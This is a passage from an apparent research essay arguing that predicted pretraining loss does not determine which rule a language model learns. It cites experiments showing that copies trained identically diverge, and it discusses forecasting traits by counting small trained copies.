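A defender of loss forecasts can reply that the experiments above leave too much undetermined because their training data are narrow. Broader data cover more of the situations where behaviour matters, so functions that behave badly there no longer have low loss. If the text behind the earlier 10-nat difference made up one token in a thousand instead of one in a million, the average loss would change by 0.01 nats. A careful comparison can detect a change of that size, and it would produce a stronger training signal to correct the behaviour.

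Some of the evidence supports this reply. Adding multiple-choice questions made Zhao and colleagues' copies agree, and so did tripling the size of the model. Every copy with about 1.5 billion weights learned the format from the same mixture that only some of the smaller copies had learned it from. Copies of BiT, which had a much larger training set, disagreed with each other far less often than copies of ResNet-50.

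Other results point the opposite way. BiT's accuracy varied more than ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. With the variation due to the limited test set removed, the standard deviation of the error was about 0.2 points for the smaller version and 2.1 for the larger.

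Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 percent on sentences that separate the two. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent and some scored 0, so extra capacity made models apply one rule consistently, but the rule differed between models. Changing the training text to favour the correct rule led more models to learn it, but some still learned the shortcut.

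Broader data and larger models can therefore remove one ambiguity but leave another, depending on whether the added data contain cases where the competing rules give different answers. The largest language model in these seed experiments has about 1.5 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about how much variation remains in frontier models.

### Forecasting conduct from a predicted loss

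Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a theory of deep learning, but they say it mainly seeks to describe coarse aggregate statistics of learning, and they do not claim it will predict a model's behaviour. They compare their own theory to physics, the search for mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they place farthest from the theory. They expect the theory to help by making the assumptions of interpretability research precise and by explaining how mechanisms form, so it would bear on behaviour indirectly.

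A predicted loss indicates how well a future model will predict text like its training text, and gives some idea of its average performance on tasks that track that loss. It does not determine which rule the model will follow when several fit the training text, or what it will do in situations that the text rarely covers. Developers also train language models further after pretraining, which a forecast of the pretraining loss does not account for. McCoy and colleagues' copies started from the same weights and diverged during such further training.

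Researchers can sometimes forecast behaviour in another way, by training many small copies of a model, counting how many show a given trait, and tracking that share as the models grow, as Zhao and colleagues did for addition. This gives a probability, which can be hard to estimate precisely. If none of 80 copies shows the trait, its true rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Forecasting a large model's behaviour also assumes that the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

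D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any required behaviour that held-out performance does not guarantee. Their results suggest that selecting for such behaviour need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data, because the same training procedure can return many equally accurate predictors. A developer can therefore choose a better-behaved model at the same loss, but can select only for behaviours that someone has thought to test.
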